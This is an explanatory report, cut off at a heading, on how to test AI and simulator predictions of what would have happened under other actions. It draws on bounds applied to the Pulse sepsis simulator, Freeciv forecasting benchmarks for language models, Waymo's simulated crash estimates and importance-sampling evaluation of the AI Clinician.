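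The researchers also used a cautious formula for chance error, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for samples of any size. With 1,000 patients and 1,000 simulated runs, Pulse fails a test at the strictest of these thresholds only if the simulated average is outside the bounds by about 15% of the measurement's range. Pulse still failed 85 tests. The table shows every quantity with at least one failure, plus two with none. The last column gives the number of failures with Manski's original bounds, out of 46 tests for each quantity.

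| Quantity | Tests | Failed | Failed with original bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride in blood | 94 | 24 | 1 |
| Sodium in blood | 94 | 21 | 9 |
| Potassium in blood | 94 | 13 | 0 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 | 9 |
| Calcium in blood | 88 | 5 | 0 |
| Glucose in blood | 96 | 5 | 1 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arteries | 70 | 3 | 0 |
| Bicarbonate in blood | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 | 0 |
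| Heart rate | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Breathing rate | 172 | 0 | 0 |

(The text of the paper counts ten quantities with failures, but its tables list these nine.) Bootstrapping, a less cautious way of allowing for chance, raised the number of failed tests from 85 to 281. Pulse consistently gave chloride levels and skin temperatures that were too low, and sodium and glucose levels that were too high. A developer can use this to decide what to fix, and a doctor to decide which outputs to ignore.

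Wrong starting values, rather than errors in how Pulse models treatment, may explain many of the failures. The version of Pulse in the study let users set a patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate and two blood pressures. It started everything else at default values, including eight of the nine quantities that failed. If a real patient arrives with abnormal sodium, the simulated patient still starts at the default level. An hour later the two will probably still differ, even if Pulse is right about how fluids affect sodium. Nanini and colleagues describe the failures as errors in the response to interventions, but the tests can't distinguish such errors from wrong starting values. Repeating the study with Pulse started from each patient's own blood tests could show which caused the failures.

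### When the closer match is the wrong one

Cornish and colleagues also compared the simulated averages directly with those of patients who had received the same treatments. For bicarbonate, they show two combinations of patient group and treatment sequence. In the first, the simulated and recorded averages are clearly apart, but the simulated average stays within the bounds for all four hours. In the second, the averages are closer together, but the simulated average is above the upper bound in the first hour. Someone who compared only the averages would have trusted the second simulation over the first, although the records show only the second to be wrong. They found similar cases for glucose, where two pairs of histograms look almost the same but only one simulation fails.

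The share of patients who got the treatment explains this. Suppose that in one group 40% of patients get a treatment and 80% of them survive, as before. A model that predicts 60% misses the recorded rate by 20 points but is well inside the bounds of 32% and 92%. In another group, 95% of patients get the treatment and 80% of them survive. The bounds are 76% and 81%, because few outcomes are missing. A model that predicts 84% for this group misses the recorded rate by only 4 points, but it must be wrong because its prediction is above the upper bound.

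This creates a problem for some broader checklists. Farzi, Kipps and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins*, require a medical model to reproduce the outcomes that patients actually had before anyone considers its predictions about other treatments. They say that passing this step is necessary but never sufficient. It is clearly not sufficient, but it may not be necessary either. If doctors chose treatments using facts that the model lacks, a correct model may fail to match the records, just as the correct car model did, and requiring a match would then reject the better model.

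### What a pass is worth

A bad model can pass these tests. A forecast that repeats the survival rate of the treated patients is always within the bounds, because setting q equal to m gives that value. In the invented population at the start of this report, 74% of the people who took the drug survived, but only 25% of the whole population would have survived if everyone had taken it. A model that predicted 74% for everyone would still pass, as would the car model that ignores old brake pads.

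An AI system that learns from records will tend to reproduce their confounding, and the bounds can't reveal that error. They can reveal when a model departs too far from the records, as Pulse did with its default values.

The tests are also weak for rare treatments. The data cover 46,708 hours of treatment from 11,677 patients. In 36% of those hours, patients got neither fluids nor vasopressors, while the rarest combinations of doses account for 0.3% each. If only 0.3% of a group gets a treatment, the bounds cover 99.7% of the possible range and almost any forecast will pass. The bounds needn't be very tight to reveal errors, since Pulse failed some tests in which only about 30% of patients followed the sequence. But an AI that recommends something unusual will face weaker tests than one that recommends what doctors already do, even though unusual advice needs more checking.

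The lack of detected errors in Pulse's heart rate is therefore hard to interpret. Pulse may simulate heart rate well, which is plausible because users can set the starting value, or the tests may have been too weak to find the errors. Other kinds of test can find different faults. Nanini and colleagues ran Pulse 1,280 times on simulated ventilator patients, using no patient records and varying seven settings across their permitted ranges. In 20 runs, all with the male body, the program broke down and gave no usable result. Lowering the male body's baseline blood volume fixed this. Pulse's maintainers had said publicly that they had never formally analyzed how the model responds to changes in its inputs.

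The tests also assume that future patients will respond as past ones did. MIMIC-III ends in 2012. If patients, bacteria or the rest of hospital care have changed since then, a model that failed on the old records might be right today, or the reverse.

Farzi and colleagues deal with weak tests by allowing a verdict of pass, fail or indeterminate. A model fails if it fails any required check, however well it does on the others. The verdict is indeterminate if the bounds are too wide to be informative or the test had too little data to find a likely error. This seems the right way to report studies like the one on Pulse, since "not refuted" otherwise sounds like approval. Evaluators must still decide how wide is too wide, and they should do so before they see the results.

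### Adding assumptions one at a time

The bounds of 32% and 92% allow for the possibility that every untreated patient would have died on the treatment, even though only a fifth of the treated patients died. That is possible but hard to believe. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on how much the two groups could differ, then checks how the answer changes as that limit changes.

In a popular version that Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, a number called Λ (lambda) sets the limit. For survival, it requires that

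1/Λ ≤ q/m ≤ Λ and 1/Λ ≤ (1 − q)/(1 − m) ≤ Λ.

Λ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. With Λ = 2, the untreated patients' chances of surviving and of dying on the treatment must each be between half and twice those of the treated patients. If 20% of the treated patients died, then between 10% and 40% of the others would have died on the treatment. So q is between 0.6 and 0.9, and survival if everyone were treated is between 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 68% and 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 86%. If the assumption is true, the records now show that the 60% forecast is too low. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) connects this model to the evaluation of algorithms that predict yes-or-no outcomes.

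Researchers can also add other kinds of assumptions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the example of assuming that the treatment harms nobody. Under this assumption, if half of the untreated patients survived, they would also have survived with the treatment, so q is at least 0.5. The table compares several assumptions.

| Assumption | Survival if everyone were treated | Forecast of 60% |
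|---|---|---|
| None | 32–92% | Possible |
| Λ = 3 | 56–88% | Possible |
| The treatment harms nobody | 62–92% | Refuted |
| Λ = 2 | 68–86% | Refuted |
| Λ = 1 (no hidden confounding) | 80% | Refuted |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends this kind of reporting, which shows readers how much each assumption contributes. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." An ordinary trial could not confirm the assumption that the treatment harms nobody.

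An evaluator also can't learn the right value of Λ from the records, but can work out how large Λ would have to be for the forecast to be correct. For the 60% forecast, Λ would have to be about 2.7, which means that 53% of the untreated patients would have died if treated, compared with 20% of the treated patients. Doctors who know how the hospital chose which patients to treat might be able to say whether the untreated patients were that much sicker.

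Different methods define the limit differently, so the numbers aren't interchangeable. Paul Rosenbaum's older model limits how much a hidden trait can change the odds of treatment between two patients with the same records. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) compares it with Tan's own model. Setting Rosenbaum's limit to 2 gives a range of about 72% to 85% in this example, slightly narrower than with Λ = 2. For sequences of treatments, *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (2023) and *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) both use separate limits for different time steps, and an analyst has to defend each of them.

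Cornish and colleagues did not use sensitivity analysis on Pulse, though they suggest it as a way to make the tests stricter, with less certain conclusions. The same approach would work for an AI adviser, because the tests need only its forecasts. An evaluator would ask the AI to predict the result of a treatment for every past patient of a certain kind, including those whose doctors chose something else. She could then list the forecasts that the records refute outright and, for each of the others, the smallest value of Λ at which it is consistent with the records. A forecast that matches the recorded survival rate is consistent at every Λ, so it would pass even if that rate was badly confounded. If no doctor has ever tried the treatment, there is no recorded survival rate, and the evaluator cannot test the forecast against the records at all.

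## Strategy games and driving simulators: running the alternative history

An evaluator can save a computer simulation, change one thing in a copy and run both versions, which is impossible with a patient's week in hospital. The changed copy shows what would have happened, so the evaluator can score a forecast of it. The infant health dataset also had simulated outcomes, but a single formula produced each one. In a strategy game or an artificial society, the outcome emerges from thousands of decisions by many players, and a forecaster has to work out how a change would spread.

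### Forecasting histories that didn't happen

After a failure, intelligence analysts often conclude that they would have avoided it if they had double-checked their assumptions or considered more hypotheses. These conclusions become lessons for next time, but they are counterfactual predictions, and there was very little research on how often they are right. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* to measure this. Real history can't be rerun, so the programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

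The published results give little detail. IARPA says in its summary that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but it gives no accuracy figures. Charles River Analytics, a participant, describes five versions of its forecasting method for five sets of challenges, also without scores.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes an IARPA-funded competition of this kind. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days analysing one of five simulations, which included the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi. Each team answered 18 "what if" questions. Members studied how the game had actually gone, drew up a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, discussed it and revised it.

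Averaging in each person's earlier forecasts, instead of using only the final ones, improved the team's error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about what actually happened made the score worse by 0.0019. Both differences are tiny and come without margins of error. The second fits Neal and colleagues' finding that accuracy about observed outcomes is a poor guide for choosing between different kinds of model. But both results are only comparisons between ways of combining forecasts, so they don't measure how good people are at counterfactual forecasting.

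### Societies with hidden rules

The Ground Truth programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, published much fuller results. Four teams each built a simulated society, and two research teams who didn't know the rules tried to work them out. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes the four worlds from the viewpoint of one research team. One was a city whose residents worked, made friends and caught diseases. The others simulated group politics and elections, a hurricane, and a country in civil conflict.

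The programme ran for 30 months in three phases, each with three tests. The researchers first had to draw a diagram of what caused what. They then had to predict outcomes, including some counterfactual ones (if this happened tomorrow, what would happen next year?). Finally, they had to recommend policies to reach a goal such as fewer casualties, and the builders ran those policies in the simulation to see their effects.

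*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports that the research teams never found more than 27% of the true causal links, and that at best 43% of the links they proposed were real. A fault in the conflict simulation spoiled its later tests. In the other three worlds, an average of 27% of predictions fell within the acceptable range, compared with 65% of recommended policies. In the second phase, the Johns Hopkins University team got only 4% of its predictions about the city right, but all its policies for the city worked.

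The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the questions and the acceptable ranges differed. A plausible reason for the gap is that you can choose a policy knowing only which option does better, but to predict its result you also need to know how much better. An AI adviser could likewise recommend good actions while being badly wrong about their effects, so a run of successful recommendations would not show that its forecasts are accurate.

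Naugle and colleagues expected that teams who understood the causes better would predict better. On its own, causal understanding explained 1% of the variation in prediction scores and 9% of the variation in policy scores. It mattered more in models that combined several factors, but the researchers were choosing among 22 factors with only 18 scores to explain, so this is weak support for their expectation. The teams also said their prediction methods had largely ignored their causal diagrams. More data did not clearly help either.

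Graziul and colleagues blame some of their errors on the names of variables. Familiar names led them to assume that things worked as they do in real life, when the simulation followed other rules. A language model that reads about a "treasury" or a "republic" in a game could make the same mistake.

### Copying a game at turn 60

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, test language models this way using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The computer controls all the players. A test of a changed world works like this:

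1. The computer plays to turn 60, and the evaluator saves the game.
2. A program turns the saved game into a written report with tables, histories and a list of events.
3. A language model reads the report and forecasts the state of the world at later turns, up to turn 270.
4. The evaluator copies the saved game and changes one thing in the copy.
5. The model learns of the change and forecasts again.
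6. The computer plays on from the altered copy, and the evaluator scores both forecasts against what happens there.

In one of these worlds, a civilization named Komi is a despotism with 19 cities at turn 60. One question is whether it will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. That outcome is Y, and Komi becoming a republic is X. The table shows three forecasts that are easy to confuse.

| Forecast | Meaning | How to find the answer |
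|---|---|---|
| P(Y) | The chance of more than 25 cities | Play on from turn 60 |
| P(Y given X) | The chance in worlds where Komi becomes a republic by itself | Collect many worlds and look only at those |
| P(Y given do(X)) | The chance if someone edits the saved game to make Komi a republic | Edit a copy and play on |

The last two kinds of forecast can differ because of confounding. A civilization must discover the technology for a republic before becoming one, and a civilization that discovers it early may already be doing well. Suppose 70% of the civilizations that become republics on their own pass 25 cities, but only 55% do when an editor imposes the change. An adviser deciding whether to change the government needs the 55% figure, because imposing the change removes the confounding, as random assignment does in a trial. Lee and colleagues have released tests of the first and third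 kinds of forecast and plan to add the second.

### What the gains measure

Lee and colleagues tried two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They scored each model's forecasts in the altered world, with and without knowledge of the change. Knowing about the change improved the Brier scores of all nine models in both tests, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

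These gains are encouraging, but a model can get one without understanding the change. Suppose Komi has a 70% chance of passing 25 cities whether or not it becomes a republic. A model first forecasts 50%. When told about the republic, it wrongly expects a benefit and raises its forecast to 60%. Its expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.22, a gain of 0.03, because the imagined effect happens to cancel part of its earlier error. The gold test is also weak because no civilization in Komi's world had more than 455 gold at turn 60, so a model could do better on treasury questions just by adding 500 to its forecast.

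Lee and colleagues also checked whether models react only to the word "if". They gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, a conditional with no real content. Its Brier score was 0.165, compared with 0.169 with ordinary wording. When the condition was the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. They conclude that the model was responding to the content of the change, not just the phrasing.

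That seems right, but lower Brier scores are better, so information about the republic made the forecasts much worse. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The model responded to the change but apparently predicted its effects badly. If the 0.165 and 0.169 come from unaltered games, some of the rise could instead be because the altered games were harder to predict. This kind of placebo test shows whether a forecaster responds to an action, but not whether it predicts the effects correctly.

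### One playthrough is a noisy answer

Freeciv uses random numbers to settle battles and other events, so the same saved game can turn out differently each time. A single playthrough shows one thing that could have happened after the change, but not how likely it was.

Lee and colleagues suggest playing each world many times and scoring forecasts against how often the event occurs. If the true chance is p, the forecast is r and f is the share of N runs in which the event happens, then

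expected value of (r − f)² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)/N.

With one run, this is the ordinary Brier score. If the forecast is 60% and the true probability is 70%, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.21, so nearly all of the score comes from chance. With 100 runs, the second term shrinks to 0.0021, and most of the score comes from the forecaster's error.

Effects are harder to measure because both branches are noisy. Suppose a change raises the chance of some event from 60% to 70%. If we run each branch once, there is a 54% chance that the two runs agree, which looks like no effect, and an 18% chance that the event happens only in the unchanged branch, which looks like harm. The standard error of the estimated effect is still nearly 7 percentage points with 100 runs of each branch, and about 2 points with 1,000.

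A benchmark with thousands of questions averages out some of this noise, but less than it would if the questions were independent. Lee and colleagues' 4,655 yes-or-no questions come from only 11 worlds, so one unlucky war can change the answers to hundreds of them.

Another way to reduce the noise is to use the same random numbers in both branches. This would also show both potential outcomes for the same case, which no trial can do. With enough such pairs, an evaluator could count how many civilizations a change harmed as well as measure its average effect. This is the kind of exception Beckers made for computer programs, whose workings we can know completely.

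But giving both branches the same luck is difficult. If an edit causes one extra battle, that battle uses up a random number, and every later event gets a different one. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger Freeciv test, compared unedited runs with runs from saved games that had been trivially edited. Only 13% of the saved turns compared were identical. Programmers could fix this by giving each event its own random number, but they would have to decide what counts as the same event in two diverging histories.

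### Right direction, wrong size

Li and colleagues used 475 worlds and 11 kinds of edit, such as destroying cities or making a leader more aggressive. From each saved game, they ran an unedited copy, a repeat of that run as a check, a copy with the real edit and a copy with a placebo edit. For example, the placebo for destroying a large city was destroying a small one. This kind of placebo changes the game itself but should have little effect, whereas Lee and colleagues' placebo changed only the wording of a question.

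They compared the effect a model predicted with the actual difference between the edited and unedited branches. This avoids the problem of errors that cancel. Their main measure is

capture = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − actual effect|) / (sum of |actual effect|).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. Suppose an edit raises one quantity by 10 and lowers another by 4, and a model predicts +25 and −6. Both directions are right, but the errors total 17 and the actual effects total 14, so the model's capture is about −0.2, which is worse than predicting no effect.

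That is roughly what happened. The table gives results for four of the 11 models in the standard worlds, and for one of them with help. Ordinary forecasts score 0 if they are no better than extending the recent trend.

| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effect correct | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 57% | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 61% | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 65% | −0.08 |
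| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 63% | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 76% | 0.13 |

All 11 models had negative capture in these worlds. Li and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster who understood the game perfectly would score only 0.39, because each branch ran once and luck makes up much of the difference between branches. But luck can't explain scores below zero, since anyone can get zero by predicting no difference between branches. The models overreacted, and most changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits as for real ones.

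GLM-5.3 made the best ordinary forecasts of the 11 models but was little better than chance at predicting the direction of effects. An evaluator who checked only its ordinary forecasts would have missed this.

The last row of the table suggests that much of the problem is missing knowledge. The manual explained the game's rules and how its computer players behave, and summarised patterns from 447 other worlds. Given the manual, GPT-5.6 Sol went from overreacting badly to beating the no-effect forecast, and mostly stopped reacting to placebos. Li and colleagues also modified Freeciv's code, so what a model knew about the ordinary game would only partly apply. A model might do better in a field it knows well, such as medicine, but the game can't show whether it would.

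A simulator can also test an AI's own proposals by carrying them out. Li and colleagues had four models advise a game-playing agent in 36 worlds, then ran each plan four times. They chose the best plan using some of the runs and judged it on the others, so that luck in the first set would not inflate its score. The final score was 2.36 points higher with the advisers' plans to choose from than with the agent's own.

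Kimi K3, the best ordinary forecaster of the four advisers, gave the worst advice. Its suggestions lowered the agent's average score by 0.66 points compared with letting the agent review its own plan, while Sol's raised it by 1.40. In one game, Claude Opus 5 pointed out that the agent had mistaken a possible loss for a certain one and told it to spend its remaining gold on a single defender, which saved two cities. With four advisers and one strategy game, this is only weak evidence that a model can be good at ordinary forecasting and still give bad advice.

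### Does skill in a game carry over to the world?

Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' yes-or-no forecasts in Freeciv with their results on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions. The rank correlation was 0.43 overall. It was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead.

This shows that the game measures something at least somewhat related to real forecasting. But the game scores also had a 0.48 correlation with a general index of AI capability, so the link could just mean that better models do better at most things. The 0.43 correlation also covers only ordinary forecasts, so we can't infer from it whether a model that correctly predicts the effect of 500 gold in Freeciv will correctly predict the effect of a tax cut.

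Li and colleagues report higher correlations between their test and real-world forecasting leaderboards, from 0.79 to 0.95, but each is based on four to six models. They argue that their test measures forecasting ability in particular, but their appendix weakens this argument. In three of four comparisons on the same models, a general capability index correlated more strongly with the leaderboards than their test did. The leaderboards, too, score only ordinary forecasts.

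There is better evidence that a weakness can carry over. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of possible values instead of a yes or no. For the most distant turns in Freeciv, more capable models gave worse ranges, with a correlation of −0.42 between capability and accuracy. They tended to extrapolate rapid growth, so the top of their range was far too high when that growth didn't continue.

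Merrill and colleagues then found the same failure outside the game, in simulated epidemics and in real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation. They had picked the real episodes because growth had stopped in them, and that selection could have produced the pattern. But the pattern also appeared, at −0.41, in 1,339 measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962 that they had not selected this way. It did not appear in influenza data, where growth is less explosive.

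Yes-or-no questions hid the problem. In Freeciv, the more capable models did better on them (a correlation of 0.45). If the question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, a model whose forecast extends to 10 million may give the same answer as one whose forecast stops at 10,000. Only a score that covers the whole range of the forecast penalises the difference.

Merrill and colleagues gave the models only unlabelled numbers in the main tests. When they also gave the country and start date of each COVID-19 series, the more capable models did better again, but naming the hyperinflation episodes made no difference. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, its response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its middle estimate was still about seven million times too high.

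So a failure in a game is a good reason to look for the same failure in real data. Success in a game is weaker evidence of how an AI will do on real data, because Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules. Lee and colleagues concede that skill at predicting them may not transfer to opponents who adapt as people do.

### A simulator that has to match the road

Whatever happens in the altered copy of a Freeciv game is, by definition, what would have happened in the game. A driving simulator's results are meant to describe real streets, so they can be wrong, as Pulse's were for sepsis patients.

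Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, used such a simulator to estimate what Waymo's self-driving cars would have done if no human had taken over. In 2019 the cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained operator in the driver's seat who could take over at any time. Operators prevented some crashes by taking over when they saw danger, so Waymo could not judge the software by the actual crashes alone.

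For each takeover, Waymo started a simulation from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, and let the software drive on for a few seconds. Waymo used the software version that had been in the car at the time, because later versions had learned from these incidents and would have looked misleadingly good.

Predicting what other road users would have done was harder. Waymo first assumed that they would have moved just as they did, and checked whether the simulated car ever occupied the same space as one of them. If it did, there might have been a collision, but the other driver might also have reacted and avoided it. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian, but the operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. If the simulated car keeps slowing while the recorded driver behind carries on, they will collide, although a real driver would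 probably have braked.

In these cases, Waymo replaced the other road user's recorded movements with movements generated by a behaviour model. The model simulates a road user who notices something unexpected, reacts after a realistic delay, and then brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo calibrated it using real crashes and near-crashes, with different versions for lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact.

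Adding 65,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, Schwall and colleagues count 47 contacts, of which 18 were actual and 29 simulated. (Two of the 29 were real contacts that the simulation predicted would have been worse without the operator.)

| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Injury possible, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
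| More serious injury expected | 0 | 0 |

Fourteen of the 18 actual contacts were rear-end collisions, mostly with another car bumping into Waymo's at low speed. But 14 of the 29 simulated contacts were collisions with turning or crossing vehicles, which are more dangerous. Operators prevented this type most often, and only one such collision actually happened, so anyone who looked only at the real crashes would have missed the pattern.

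How far to trust the 29 simulated collisions depends on the behaviour model. In one, a car was coming towards Waymo's on the wrong side of the road at night. Waymo's car stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. If he had swerved in time, the cars would not have collided.

The model also gives only one reaction to each situation, which is the same weakness as playing a game once. Suppose that in each of 100 takeovers, one driver in ten would have reacted too late to avoid a collision. Simulating only a typical driver would produce no collisions, when we should expect about ten. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations might include some collisions that would not have happened and miss others that would have, and they suggest using a range of reactions instead.

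The procedure as they describe it has a further bias. The behaviour model runs only after the first check has found a possible collision, so it can remove collisions from the count but never add one. If a driver braked in reality because the operator's manoeuvre alerted him, the first check would still have him braking and could miss a collision.

### What later crashes can confirm

Waymo can test some parts of its simulator directly. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company uses closed tracks to check, for example, that the simulated car brakes hard the same way the real one does. But the company can't use a track to find out how a particular stranger would have reacted.

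Driverless operation can test the predicted total number of contacts, because no operator can take over to prevent them. The 2019 figures imply about 7.5 contacts per million miles without operators, compared with about 3 per million that actually happened with operators present. Three million driverless miles in similar conditions should therefore produce about 23 contacts if the simulations are right, and about 9 if the operators had prevented none.

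The 65,000 driverless miles in the report were far too few for this. They produced one contact, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 86 per million miles. Schwall and colleagues say the mileage was too small to draw conclusions about severe crashes. None occurred in the 2019 data, in reality or in simulation, but even if they happened once per five million miles on average, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing none in 6.1 million miles.

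More driverless miles help with both problems, but those miles are driven by newer software, often on new streets and in different traffic. If the crash rate turns out lower than the simulations implied, the simulator may have been too pessimistic in 2019 or the software may have improved since. To separate these explanations, Waymo would need to simulate takeovers from the same software version and the same area as its driverless miles. Comparing the crash rate with that of human drivers is harder still, because Waymo counted every contact, while an official US estimate is that 60% of crashes that only damage property are never reported to the police.

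Even if the two rates matched perfectly, the individual predictions could still be wrong. The simulator could predict ten collisions that would not have happened, miss ten that would have, and get the total right. An insurer needs only the total to set a premium, but an engineer who changes the software because of one simulated collision is relying on that collision being realistic. No amount of further driving will show how the driver on the wrong side of the road would have behaved.

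## A sepsis treatment recommender: valuing advice that doctors did not follow

After each takeover, Waymo could let its software keep driving in a simulator. Medical researchers have tried to estimate from hospital records alone how many patients would survive if an AI, rather than doctors, chose the treatments.

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a Boston database, and presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted patients at each step into 750 groups, called states, by their measurements. The system could recommend any of 25 dose combinations in each state. The researchers counted how patients moved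 between states after each combination, and an algorithm used those counts to find the doses that should lead to the most survivors.

The researchers then valued the AI's choices on a scale where survival is worth +100 and death −100. Using records of 79,073 other admissions, they estimated a value of 56.9 for the doctors' own treatment and 84.5 for the AI's, although no doctor had ever followed the AI's advice.

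If every outcome counted in full, a value of 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients die. The researchers discounted outcomes by 1% for each step into the future, so for stays of 13 steps the figure would be about 2%. The actual death rate in those hospitals was 16.4%. The estimate therefore implies that better dosing of two familiar treatments would prevent at least half of the deaths, although the researchers themselves noted that attempts to find new life-saving treatments for sepsis had failed for over a decade.

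### Making a few patients stand in for the rest

In this field, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how well another would do. Its basic method is importance sampling.

Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same state. Doctors give a high dose to 100 of them, and 80 of the 100 survive. The AI would have given the high dose to everyone. Importance sampling counts each of the 100 patients ten times, so the 80 survivors become 800 out of 1,000, and the estimate is 80% survival. The other 900 patients count for nothing, because their outcomes don't show what the high dose would have done. Hidden confounding distorts this estimate just as it distorts a simple comparison. (The bounds used on Pulse allow for such confounding, but they are much wider.)

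For a stay with several decisions, the weight is a product over the time steps:

w = [P_AI(a₁ | s₁) / P_doctors(a₁ | s₁)] × [P_AI(a₂ | s₂) / P_doctors(a₂ | s₂)] × …

Here s is the patient's state at each step, a is the dose the doctors actually gave, and each P is the chance that the AI or the doctors would choose that dose in that state. The estimated value of the AI's policy is the average of weight times outcome R over all N patients:

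V = (1/N) × Σ (w × R).

If every kind of patient had some chance of getting each dose the AI would choose, and the estimated probabilities of doctors' choices are right, this estimate is correct on average. But it can be far off in any one dataset. Suppose that at each step the AI recommends a single dose, and doctors choose that dose one time in ten. The chance that a record matches the AI for all five steps is 1 in 100,000, so a matching record gets a weight of 100,000. Among 79,073 patients with five-step stays, we should expect less than one match on average. If there are none, the estimate is zero. If there is one and that patient survives, the estimate is 100,000 × 100 ÷ 79,073, or about 126, though the highest possible value is 100.

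*Weighted* importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate between −100 and 100 but introduces a bias, which shrinks as the number of matching records grows. With a single matching record, the estimate equals that patient's outcome, so if that patient survived, the AI would get a perfect score.

### How many patients really count

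The effective sample size measures how much information is left after weighting. A common formula is (Σw)² ÷ Σw², where w is the weight of each record. A hundred records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100, but if one record has a weight of 99 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, the effective size falls to about 4.

Some months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed how serious this problem is. Three of the AI Clinician paper's five authors also co-wrote it. The team trained a similar system on the Boston records, also with 750 states and 25 doses, and held back 3,855 patients to evaluate it. On average, only 25 of those patients had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for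 patients in general, because short stays are easier to match. Even a policy of always giving the doctors' most common dose left only 167 usable patients.

To avoid discarding records, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the AI as if it picked its preferred dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time, so that no record would get a weight of exactly zero. However, the records that agree most closely with the AI still dominate the estimate. If the 1% is shared equally among the other 24 doses, and doctors are equally likely to give the preferred dose or a particular alternative, a single mismatch makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would.

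They also sensibly restricted the AI to doses that doctors gave fairly often. In a later defence of the system, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose. This is some reassurance that the AI does not recommend strange treatments, but it is less reassuring about the evaluation. If doctors agree with the AI 5% of the time at each step, only one record in 3.2 million will match its recommendations for five steps in a row.

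The way researchers group patients matters too. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment just 26% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues checked a related problem by keeping the AI's policy fixed and re-estimating the doctors' policy from 500 different groupings. The lower estimate for the AI's policy exceeded the upper estimate for the doctors' policy in 66.4% of cases. They had chosen their final system from 500 candidates because it had the best lower estimate, so its score on the Boston records was bound to be too high. They rightly tested it on records from different hospitals, but any bias in the method itself would affect that test too.

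### Combining the weights with a model

A doubly robust estimate begins with a model's prediction and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. For a single decision it is

V = (1/N) × Σ [ m(s, AI's dose) + w × (R − m(s, dose given)) ],

where m is the outcome the model predicts for a patient in state s on a given dose. Suppose the model predicts 70% survival on the high dose in the earlier example. Of the 100 patients who got that dose, 80 survived, which is 10 points better than predicted. The weights apply this correction to all 1,000 patients, and the estimate becomes 80%.

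The method is called doubly robust because only one of its two parts, the model or the weights, needs to be right. A correct model's errors average zero, so faulty weights don't bias the estimate, and correct weights make up for a faulty model. The estimate also tends to vary less than with weighting alone, because the large weights multiply the model's errors instead of whole outcomes. For a sequence of decisions, researchers apply a similar correction at each step. Hidden confounding can still make both parts wrong.

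A long sequence also leaves few matching records to correct the model with, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. Gottesman and colleagues' model valued their AI's policy at about 70, even though a value of 50 would have meant that nobody died, because they discounted later outcomes more steeply than Komorowski and colleagues did. Their weighted doubly robust estimate suggested that the AI did better than the doctors, but it retained some of the model's overestimation. When they used weights without a model, the AI's apparent advantage disappeared, and a policy of never treating anyone scored highest.

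### The policy of giving no drugs

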